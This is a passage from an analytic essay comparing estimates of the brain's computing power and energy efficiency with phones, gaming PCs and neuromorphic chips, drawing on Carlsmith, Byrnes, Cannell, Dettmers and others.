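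An estimate of the brain's computing also has to include what determines when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but this part can still be large because a model neuron may need updating every millisecond, even though it fires only once in several seconds. One of the simplest models, which adds up inputs until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as the middle estimate for all the synapses. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the ion channels in a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

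Learning requires additional computation, but how much is very uncertain because nobody knows the rules by which synapses change with experience. Carlsmith guesses that it fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He makes a similar guess about signals that don't use ordinary synapses, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and the activity of non-neuronal cells. These may matter, but most are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes, so a computer could probably simulate them with less computation than spikes require.

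### Which details matter?

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 is low compared with the estimates for simulating the brain in detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who studied brain emulation at Oxford, listed figures from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43, for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules. When they polled people at a workshop on emulation, most thought it would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. They were answering a harder question than Carlsmith's, which doesn't require emulation.

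Even so, it is hard to know what to leave out without knowing what the parts do. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They found interesting patterns but no useful account of how the chip processes information. Biologists have also had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

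Experts fall back on different defaults when estimating how much computing the brain does. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Carlsmith found that this choice largely determined what experts told him. Neither side can currently provide the evidence the other asks for, so estimates vary widely even among people who agree on nearly all the biology.

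### How complicated is a single neuron?

Dendrites, the branching fibres that carry a neuron's inputs to its cell body, are the best candidate for hidden complexity. They can produce their own spikes, which in one set of recordings were five to ten times as frequent as the spikes that leave the cell. Simple models leave out these spikes because they treat dendrites as wires.

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and was then advising Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why computation in dendrites might not add many FLOPs. Dendrites form a tree, so each branch can combine only the inputs that reach it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. If it just adds them up and applies one threshold-like step, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the step, it needs 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own step before passing the results on, it needs 1,120. Even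 a neuron with a separate step for every input would need only about eleven times as many FLOPs as the simple one.

However, Carlsmith points out that the argument compares two models that compute at every moment. If the program does nothing until a spike arrives, the simple model needs very little computation, and checking a hundred or a thousand branches every millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred or a thousand.

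In 2020, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed the current through NMDA receptors, a type of ion channel that stays open for a relatively long time, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from these receptors.

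Carlsmith calculated that the large network does about 10 million multiply-and-add operations to imitate one millisecond of the neuron's activity, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Imitating 100 billion neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 could imitate only about 4,000 neurons.

This is the most concrete evidence for a very high figure, but it has several weaknesses. Beniaguev and his colleagues treated the size of their network as an upper limit and expected that someone might find a smaller one. They were also imitating a simulation, so their result depends on its accuracy, and they required precise timing for each spike, which the brain may not need. An earlier study by Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a two-layer network to predict the responses of another simulated neuron and explained 94 percent of the variation. Much of the larger network's computation also goes to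 reading every input over the previous 35 milliseconds, when most real synapses would have been silent.

The deeper problem is that predicting something can take far more computing than the thing itself performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but could not be used as one. To get around this, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living neuron a task that needs a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits. If one neuron could do it, the high figure would be very hard to dismiss. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that one could.

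### The case for 10^21

Dettmers reached almost the same number in 2015 without training any networks. He compared a neuron to a convolutional network, a type of image-recognition program that slides small filters across a picture. On this view, a dendritic spike does what such a program does when it keeps the strongest response in a small area and ignores the weaker ones nearby. His calculation multiplies these figures together:

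- 86 billion neurons
- 200 updates a second
- 10,000 synapses per neuron
- 250 dendritic branches per neuron
- 25, for effects that linger over several time steps in the synapses and the branches

Dettmers estimated the brain's computing at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound because it leaves out learning, electrical synapses, gene regulation and much else.

Byrnes replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies things it should add. Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every pair, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could calculate the activity on each branch and pass on a summary. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of recalculating the effects of earlier time steps, and skip the synapses that have received nothing recently, which is most of them. Byrnes estimated that these changes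 together would cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He asked people not to quote the result as his own estimate, since he was only arguing against Dettmers's.

The formula is also inconsistent with other figures in Dettmers's essay. It implies 860 trillion synapses (86 billion neurons with 10,000 each), but he gives the adult brain about 10 trillion. He also notes that 50 billion of the neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have about 15 inputs each. Using his total for synapses would make the answer 86 times smaller, before accounting for any of Byrnes's objections.

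Dettmers also argues that nobody should expect to match the brain with less computing. The brain uses a lot of energy, and he cites evidence that animals have about as many neurons as their diet can support, so evolution must have strongly favored using each one efficiently. He calls it arrogant to think that engineers who don't understand the brain's learning algorithm will improve on it. His warning against expecting easy reductions in computing is fair, but his argument shows only that the brain is a good design for something built out of cells and powered by glucose. It leaves open how much arithmetic a chip would need to do the same work.

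### The case for 10^14

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and uses low-end values for nearly every input. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to a calculation that rounded up several figures and treated every neuron as if it had the thousands of synapses typical of the cortex's large pyramidal cells. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better guess than 1.

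Byrnes suspects that even his allowance of one FLOP per event is generous, and cites a model of pyramidal cells in which synapses work in small clusters. A cluster triggers a dendritic spike only if all its synapses fire together, and any one cluster is enough. This amounts to a set of ANDs joined by ORs, and a chip can do either operation with much fewer resources than a FLOP requires. He strongly suspects that dendrites do other things as well, so he offers the model as suggestive.

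He expects a lower figure mainly because programmers would reimplement the brain's method, while a count of synaptic events is closer to the computing needed to emulate the brain. He adds that the brain uses some of its computing for things like smell, and that evolution has had very little time to adapt it to science. For these reasons he calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound".

Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s is too confident. It is ten times lower than Carlsmith's middle estimate, and it assumes one FLOP per event, the least certain number in the formula. If the right number were 100, the estimate would be 10^16. Byrnes could still be right if reimplementation saves as much computation as he believes, because the savings would cancel the extra complexity, but nobody can measure them without knowing the brain's algorithm. Carlsmith also finds the arguments that less than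 his range would be enough more convincing than the arguments that more is necessary, though he notes that it is always easier to show that a number is enough than that it is required.

### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Another method estimates the brain's computing power without analyzing neurons. If a machine can already do the job of one part of the brain, the estimate is the machine's computing power multiplied by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part.

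The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It takes in light through about 100 million cells and sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and movement, which he thought a computer could do with 10^9 calculations a second. He scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

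Carlsmith describes two problems with Moravec's estimate in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare them by weight, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so scaling up Moravec's retina figure could give anything from 10^12 to 10^15. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, adjust to different lighting and signal when something expected fails to appear.

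More recent neural networks predict the retina's output on natural images better than other models do. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that running them for one retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The choice of program therefore changes the answer even more than the choice of scaling factor, and the networks may well use far more arithmetic than the retina's job needs.

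Estimates based on image recognition are much lower. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people, uses about 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The primary visual cortex has roughly 0.3 to 3 percent of the brain's neurons, and dividing by that share gives 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and such networks make mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith treats estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

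In 2019, Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, compared Google's Inception network with human vision, the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 with hearing, and Google's translation system with language. By Carlsmith's account, Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity. His individual comparisons put such a machine's capacity at 10 to 1,000 times the brain's, which implies that the brain's is only 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

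Byrnes later made a similar estimate using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that one forward and one backward pass through it, about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs in total, is comparable to a 0.3-second thought in the roughly one tenth of the cortex that handles language and abstract ideas. That implies 10^12 FLOP/s for that part and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole cortex. In the comments, Cannell put the two passes at closer to 8 × 10^11 FLOPs, which would nearly triple the estimate.

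All these comparisons assume that the machine does the same work as the brain region. GPT-3 wrote fluently but reasoned much worse than people, and a model that reasoned as well might need far more arithmetic per thought. The brain region might also be doing several other jobs. Either problem would make the estimate for the brain too low. Still, comparisons for vision, speech and language repeatedly give low estimates, and anyone who accepts an estimate of 10^21 has to explain why programs can do all three respectably with a tiny fraction of that computing.

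### Energy and traffic

The energy method gives an upper limit on how much computing the brain could do. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a brain running on twenty watts can erase only so many bits a second. Sandberg put the maximum at about 2 × 10^22. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to require more computing than this kind of limit allows. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOPs a second is within a factor of about twenty of Sandberg's maximum, and a FLOP on an ordinary chip erases many bits. So either neurons operate close to the physical limit of efficiency, or most of the operations in his formula don't correspond to anything the brain uses energy for.

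The communication method measures how fast a machine can move information between its parts. Engineers test supercomputers by timing a search through a huge random network, and report the result in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats synapses as the brain's edges and multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The fastest supercomputer on this test in 2014 reached 2.3 × 10^13, near the bottom of that range.

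To convert the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at a handful of computers and found that they had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. A computer with that ratio and the brain's TEPS would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The method is less independent of estimates based on computation than AI Impacts suggests, because it uses the same product as Carlsmith, synapses multiplied by spikes per second. It adds only the ratio of traffic to arithmetic in some existing computers, which reflects how engineers built them. A brain-like program might leave most of their arithmetic circuits idle. The method is more useful as a warning that moving data may be harder than doing arithmetic, a problem that affects a gaming PC more than a supercomputer. Carlsmith hadn't vetted the method's estimates, and discussed them mostly to encourage further work.

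### What the estimates mean for a phone, a laptop and a gaming PC

The table converts the main estimates into numbers of RTX 4090 cards. The last column shows the power needed at the efficiency of a 500-watt gaming PC with one of those cards, about 6,000 femtojoules per operation.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with his hundredfold saving | 10^12 | 0.01 | 6 W |
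| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.1 | 60 W |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 1.2 | 600 W |
| Carlsmith, middle estimate | 10^15 | 12 | 6 kW |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 1,200 | 600 kW |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 12 million | 6 GW |

At the same efficiency, a 5-watt phone could do about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s and a 50-watt laptop about 8 × 10^12. The phone comes close only if Byrnes is right about the hundredfold saving, while the laptop roughly matches the bottom of Carlsmith's range. On the middle estimate, a gaming PC is about twelve times too weak, but the estimate is uncertain by much more than that. The PC might be powerful enough, because Carlsmith counts 8-bit FLOPs and Cannell puts the graphics card's speed as high as 10^15 FLOP/s at lower precision. That speed applies only to the dense arithmetic that GPUs are built for.

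If the brain's work takes 10^13 FLOP/s, a gaming PC can do enough arithmetic, and the third premise of the argument about phones and PCs is true. If it takes 10^17, the brain no longer supports the premise, but the premise could still be true, because a better program might need much less. Ruling out a gaming PC would require showing that no program could do the job with 10^14 FLOP/s, and none of the four estimation methods can show that.

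Chess shows that a task can need far less computing than the brain performing it uses. Christiano said in 2018 that playing much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible. He thinks a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Estimating the computing needed for chess from grandmasters' brains would have given a figure millions of times too high.

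But Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods for at least some tasks to be close to the most efficient possible and to use most of its resources. If running a company or inventing a new branch of science is one of those tasks, it would require about as much computing as the brain does, and a gaming PC's chances of doing it would depend on whether the brain's figure is nearer 10^14 or 10^17.

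## Can chips do the brain's work on the brain's power?

Carlsmith's estimates cover the number of operations the brain performs but not the energy each one uses. That energy matters most for a phone, which has only about five watts available.

### From watts to operations

At 10^14 synaptic events a second, the brain uses 0.2 picojoules per event (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules, or 1,000 femtojoules). This figure is the brain's total energy use, including upkeep, divided by the number of synaptic events. At 10^13 events a second, the low end of the estimates, it would be 2 picojoules.

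The gaming PC uses 6 picojoules per standard FLOP, thirty times the brain's 0.2, but much of the gap comes from precision. Synapses seem to work at around 5 bits, and numbers with fewer bits take much less energy to multiply. At Cannell's figure of about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, a PC with an RTX 4090 uses 0.5 picojoules per operation. That puts a gaming card from 2022 within a factor of three of the brain. A 500-watt PC with a newer chip would match the brain at 2.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second.

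The table shows what five watts would buy at each level of efficiency.

| Energy per operation | What it corresponds to | Operations per second on 5 watts | Share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pJ | RTX 4090 PC, standard precision | 8 × 10^11 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 pJ | RTX 4090 PC, short numbers | 10^13 | 10% |
| 0.2 pJ | The brain, at 10^14 events a second | 2.5 × 10^13 | 25% |
| 0.05 pJ | What a phone needs for full speed | 10^14 | 100% |

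A phone as efficient as the brain would therefore need four hours to do an hour of the brain's thinking. To keep up, it would have to be four times as efficient as the brain or run a program that needs fewer operations. If Byrnes is right that a good program needs only a hundredth of the brain's operations, the phone would have to do 10^12 a second, and a phone with the 4090's efficiency on short numbers could do ten times that.

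But a chip reaches these speeds only when the numbers it needs are already beside its arithmetic circuits, and usually they aren't.

### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

Sending a bit down a wire takes energy in proportion to the wire's length. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that ordinary chips use about 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre. Fetching one byte from a GPU's memory chips, which are a centimetre or more from its arithmetic circuits, therefore takes at least 8 picojoules, sixteen times as much as multiplying two short numbers.

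Cannell did this calculation for the brain in the comments under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, rounding the energy needed to fetch data from memory to 10 picojoules a byte. If each of 10^14 synaptic events a second needs one byte from memory, fetching alone takes a kilowatt, fifty times what the whole brain uses and twice what the gaming PC uses. A phone that used all of its five watts for fetching, leaving none for arithmetic, could fetch 5 × 10^11 bytes a second, 1/200 of the required rate.

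His original essay gives a much larger figure, 300 kilowatts, for a similar job. It assumes that the program reads every synapse a hundred times a second from memory three centimetres away. The kilowatt figure above covers only the synapses that a spike has just reached. Nearly all of the difference comes from reading silent synapses, so a program that skips them could save most of the power without any change to the chip.

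A synapse doesn't use energy to move its weight, because it stores the weight in its own physical structure and multiplies on the spot, by letting more or less current flow into the next neuron when a spike arrives. Only the spike has to travel, and one spike serves thousands of synapses. Cannell estimates that the brain sends about 10,000 times less data over long distances than a machine that has to move the weights. The brain still uses a lot of energy on communication, as Levy and Calvert found, but it sends results rather than weights.

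GPUs reduce the burden of moving data to and from memory by using each fetched number many times. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes 2 billion operations, but only 3 million numbers have to travel to or from memory, including the answer. Multiplying one such table by a single list of 1,000 numbers takes only 2 million operations but still requires fetching the table's million numbers. A GPU can do up to 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so in the second case its arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99 percent of the time.

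A brain's work looks like the second case, since each weight is applied to one incoming signal at a time. Data centres can often turn it into the first case by answering many people at once with the same parameters, so that one fetch serves them all. A phone with one owner mostly can't, which puts small devices at a disadvantage that comparisons of watts and FLOPs don't show.

Cannell doesn't expect ordinary chip-making to fix this. He thinks the arithmetic in GPUs is within a factor of 10 to 100 of its practical energy limit, and that wires will hardly improve. The remedy is to move the memory closer to the arithmetic, as designers of neuromorphic chips try to do.

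### Sparse events and dense arithmetic

GPUs also handle the brain's sparse connections badly. Cannell accepted Byrnes's count of 10^14 synaptic events a second but replied that a GPU would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to reproduce them.

He says that connections in the cortex are at least ten times sparser than they would be if every neuron in a patch connected to every other. A GPU runs fastest on a full table of connections, so the programmer has to fill in zeros for the missing ones. The 10^14 real synapses become 10^15 entries, most of them zero. The GPU then processes the whole table a hundred times a second to keep up with the fastest ordinary firing, although the average neuron fires far less often. That comes to 10^17 entries a second.

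At 0.5 picojoules each, that is 50 kilowatts, so no home computer could do it. But the figure is rough. A few months later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell put the same conversion at perhaps 10^16, which would mean 5 kilowatts. Both figures assume that the program keeps the brain's wiring and stores one number per synapse.

Byrnes rejects that assumption. The brain may represent something by activating a random, scattered subset of neurons from a huge pool, but a programmer could represent the same thing with a serial number. Neurons in the cortex come in closely connected groups of about a hundred, called minicolumns. He guesses that a future programmer would write one routine for whatever a minicolumn does instead of simulating each neuron in it.

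### Copying a brain or copying its method

Cannell's numbers are therefore closer to what emulation would require, while Byrnes is asking about reimplementation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator. Someone with two numbers and a laptop can have the processor multiply them, which takes a few clock cycles. They could also write a program that simulates a calculator's chip, tracking how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another, and then press the simulated buttons. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more computation, and so more energy.

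Besides the Super Nintendo emulators, he mentions a program that simulates every transistor of some very early video games. In 2011, the fastest PC available couldn't run the program's simulation of Pong, a 1972 game, in real time. Yet a beginner can write a playable Pong that uses very little of a PC's processing power.

So copying a machine can take far more resources than doing its job. But the examples make the case for reimplementation look stronger than it is, because we know what a calculator does and have no comparable description of the cortex.

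It also isn't clear whether silicon suits the brain's method better or worse than neurons do. Byrnes compares this to translating one program into the instructions of two different processors, where it can run well on one and badly on the other. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and their fastest fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Chips are roughly a million times faster on both counts. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for slow signals. If so, a chip could do without it. Neurons have the advantage in storage, since each synapse stores its own number where it is used.

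Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim for silicon. He argues that a builder whose hardware can do a billion sequential operations per second needs fewer operations in total than one limited to a hundred per second, because some tasks take far more operations in parallel than in sequence. He thinks this should be obvious to a clear thinker.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell answers that running a chip this way wastes it. A modern GPU has almost 100 billion transistors, and in one clock cycle it could run either one step of an ordinary sequential program or tens or even hundreds of thousands of low-precision operations. He also points out that the AI systems that work best are highly parallel, like the brain. Yudkowsky is right about some tasks, most clearly long exact calculations, but neither he nor Cannell shows that inventing a theory or running a company is one of them.

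Cannell also cites video games as a reason to doubt that software in general can yield large savings. Each new console or graphics card gave programmers room for new tricks, most of which they found within a few years. He doubts that any engineer will ever get a modern game engine to run on a graphics card from around 2000. This is good evidence about mature software for a task that programmers understand, but weak evidence about the brain's method, which nobody has yet written down.

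### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

If the brain's energy efficiency is close to the physical limit, engineers have little room to improve on it, and a phone running on a quarter of the brain's power would probably fall short of the brain. If the brain wastes most of its energy, a phone might one day match it and use less power than it has available. Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about the brain's efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

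Yudkowsky thinks the brain is hugely wasteful, partly because neurons have to pump ions back after every spike. He estimates that its computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. By that estimate, a machine at the limit could do the brain's work on about 40 microwatts.

Cannell argued in 2022 that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. His starting point is Landauer's limit, about 0.02 electronvolts per erased bit at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). He argues that reliable computing needs several times more, from about 0.1 electronvolts per bit for error-prone circuits to 1 for dependable ones. Then he adds up two costs:

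- **Synapses.** He treats each synaptic event as one rough multiplication. A synapse does this with a flow of charged particles, and because the flow is noisy, it needs many particles to be accurate. Accuracy equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 of them. For the whole brain, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt, depending on how many events there are.
- **Wiring.** He models a nerve fibre or a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from its neighbour and pays for the copy. His figures imply about a million kilometres of fibre carrying 10 bits a second, which takes about 1 watt.

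The total is 1 or 2 watts, compared with the 10 he allows the brain. In his reply to Byrnes, he called the lower count of events the better median. On that count, the synapses need only a tenth of a watt, and the wiring accounts for nearly all of the power.

In the comments under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky said he couldn't see how synaptic transmission could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. He argued that each spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules at a synapse and sets thousands of ions flowing, that cells must pump all of these back, and that each movement irreversibly dissipates energy. When Cannell explained the 100,000 particles, Yudkowsky replied that the claim "sounds like physical nonsense".

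Cannell answered that the molecules aren't redundant, because a noisy analog device gets its precision from having many of them. He added that a synapse also stores its weight and updates it, and that a digital circuit doing all of this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. They agreed about chips, however. Yudkowsky cited a claim that analog circuits could multiply using a hundredth of the energy of digital ones, and Cannell said this sounded about right.

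Another commenter found a weakness in both positions. Cannell had calculated the energy needed to model a synapse to a certain accuracy, which isn't necessarily the energy needed for the synapse's contribution to thought. Engineers in the 1980s could have shown that their transistor gates needed nearly all the energy they used, but a smaller gate redesigned from scratch would still have used less.

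The fullest rebuttal is *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, which a pseudonymous writer called DaemonicSigil published in 2023. DaemonicSigil disputes each of Cannell's costs:

- Reliability doesn't have to cost extra, because a machine can recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit and lose only Landauer's minimum.
- Nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has a minimum cost of less than 0.32 electronvolts, against about 6,000 for Cannell's analog one.
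- Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so moving has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, including brains and GPUs, which lose the energy in a bit whenever they erase it. Reversible computers could in principle recover that energy, but he said hardly anyone was working on them and they might never be practical at room temperature. Byrnes pointed out that "near the thermodynamic limit" sounds much stronger than "near the limit unless somebody builds a reversible computer", and Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

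That left the wires, the larger part of his total. One entrant in the prize contest tested the tile model against a thick coaxial cable. At 5 gigahertz, a 100-metre length turns 906 of every 1,000 milliwatts into heat, but by the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel it can carry about 160 billion bits a second. That is roughly 0.05 femtojoules of heat per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a lower bound. The wires in processors use 10 to 100 femtojoules, which the entrant attributed to engineering constraints.

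Byrnes, who has a physics background, explained why the tile model is misleading. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal travels so fast that the voltage rises everywhere along the wire together. No part holds an old bit that its neighbour has to overwrite, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to the wire.

The contest's organiser, a self-described layman, judged the entries in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but he now thought that the tile model was probably invalid and that its claims needed more detail and peer review. He still found Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

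The critics seem to be right about the physics, and Cannell is probably right that nobody is about to build a computer that reaches Landauer's limit. But physical limits matter less for phones than either side's tone suggests. Even Cannell's floor of about 2 watts is below what a phone draws, so his argument rules out doing the brain's work on microwatts with conventional hardware, but not doing it on a phone. The practical obstacle is still the 10 picojoules that today's chips use to fetch a byte.

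Byrnes considers the dispute unimportant for AI risk, because the world will run out of GPUs long before it runs out of electricity to power them. Cannell largely agrees, but makes an exception for robots and phones, which have to carry their own power supply.

### Does thinking depend on the material?

Some philosophers and scientists think this arithmetic takes for granted that a chip can do what neurons do if given enough power. Philosophers call that assumption substrate independence, the idea that thinking doesn't depend on any particular physical material.

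Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues against substrate independence in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). He points out that every real system that processes information uses energy, and that the amount depends on what the system is made of, so the material matters. Drawing on evidence from ecology, neuroscience and computing, he concludes that people can't rely on substrate independence to show that AI is feasible or that we might be living in a simulation. His argument counts against machine intelligence only if the energy would cost more than anyone could pay, and a chip that used a thousand times the brain's power would still be cheap to run. The objection is much more serious for a phone, which can't draw that much power.

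Thagard is also cautious about consciousness. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, a Polish article on whether consciousness depends on its material, opens with a passage in which Thagard allows that some computer simulations might turn out to be conscious. He finds it equally plausible that they won't, just as simulated ocean waves aren't wet. The comparison works less well for intelligence, because a simulated calculator still gives the right answer, which is as useful as a real calculator's.

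Chirimuuta goes further than Thagard. She calls a system practically medium independent if people could feasibly run a formal description of it on a fundamentally different material, and if that description accounts for everything the system is known to do. Today's artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the brain's chemistry. A description that included every molecule might meet the second, but no one could feasibly run it.

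To explain why evolution would have produced a brain that fails this test, she asks you to imagine signalling with your forearm. With a digital code, where the arm is either up or down, you send one bit. You can send far more by using the angle of the arm, but then the code depends on the way an arm moves and is hard to transfer to, say, a lamp. Brains evolved with little energy to spare, so she expects them to work more like the angled arm. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum essay about consciousness, similarly argues that keeping software separate from hardware takes energy and that there was never an evolutionary reason to spend it. Chirimuuta also cites a related 2026 argument by Milinkovic and Aru about the difference between digital and biological computation.

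Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. She uses "human-like" to mean a machine that has all the human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She explicitly leaves open the possibility of an "alien" form of information processing that people might want to call intelligence. A system that matched a capable person's intellectual work by some other method wouldn't contradict her, so her argument counts mainly against emulation.

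Chirimuuta admits that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail they can leave out, and mentions a very simplified model of part of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. The philosopher Zoe Drayson has defended the older view against arguments like hers. Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how the brain processes information, but says that a computation is a formal pattern that another material could also carry out. The two may disagree little in practice, since Drayson is talking about what is possible in principle and Chirimuuta about what is feasible to build.

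Chirimuuta's reasoning about evolution also leaves engineers an option, because if a system saves energy by exploiting the peculiarities of its material, a chip can do the same with silicon. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed this in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so programmers can write a program once and copy it to millions of machines. The program is in that sense immortal, and Hinton thinks giving up this immortality could save a huge amount of energy. Each chip could be cheap, slightly irregular and analog, and would learn to use its own quirks. What it learned would work only on that chip and would be lost when the chip broke, so he called this mortal computation.

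Hinton's proposal allows for intelligent, low-power chips, but it suggests that a chip using very little power may have to give up exact copying. That would change the worry about phones and gaming PCs, which is largely that one leaked file could put a dangerous system on millions of devices. With mortal computation, the numbers stored in one phone would be useless in another. Each phone would have to learn for itself, perhaps by training on another phone's answers, which also takes time and energy.

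## How close have brain-inspired chips come?

A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, and engineers have spent decades trying to build chips that do the same. They call a chip neuromorphic if its design borrows something from nervous systems, such as spikes or memory placed beside the arithmetic circuits. Some neuromorphic chips are digital and compute only when a spike arrives. Analog in-memory chips store weights as physical quantities in their memory cells and do arithmetic with electric currents.

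### Chips that wait for spikes

A spiking chip divides a network among many small cores, each with its own memory. It works like this:

1. Each core keeps a running total for every neuron it simulates, which plays the part of the neuron's voltage. It also stores the weights of the synapses leading to those neurons.
2. When a neuron somewhere on the chip fires, a short message with its address travels to the cores that need it.
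3. Each core looks up the synapses belonging to that address and adds their weights to the totals of the receiving neurons.
4. At the end of each time step, often a millisecond, any neuron whose total has passed a threshold sends its own message and starts again.

A synapse that receives no message needs no lookup and no addition, so a network that sends few messages uses little energy. The chip still leaks some current when idle.

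IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. It drew 63 milliwatts while processing 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second. Each synaptic event took about 26 picojoules, 130 times the brain's 0.2. IBM reported that an ordinary processor simulating the same network used 176,000 times as much energy per event. That comparison overstates TrueNorth's advantage, because ordinary processors simulate spikes inefficiently and could have analysed the video without simulating them.

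Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with up to 8,192 neurons. Its messages can carry a number as well as an address, so it can run networks more like those in ordinary AI. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems of up to 1,152 of these chips. The largest, Hala Point, has up to a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about 1/800 of the brain's synapses. Intel gave its maximum power as 2,600 watts, so it uses about 100,000 times as much power per synapse as the brain. The chips work much faster than neurons, however, so the gap is smaller for tasks that can use the speed.

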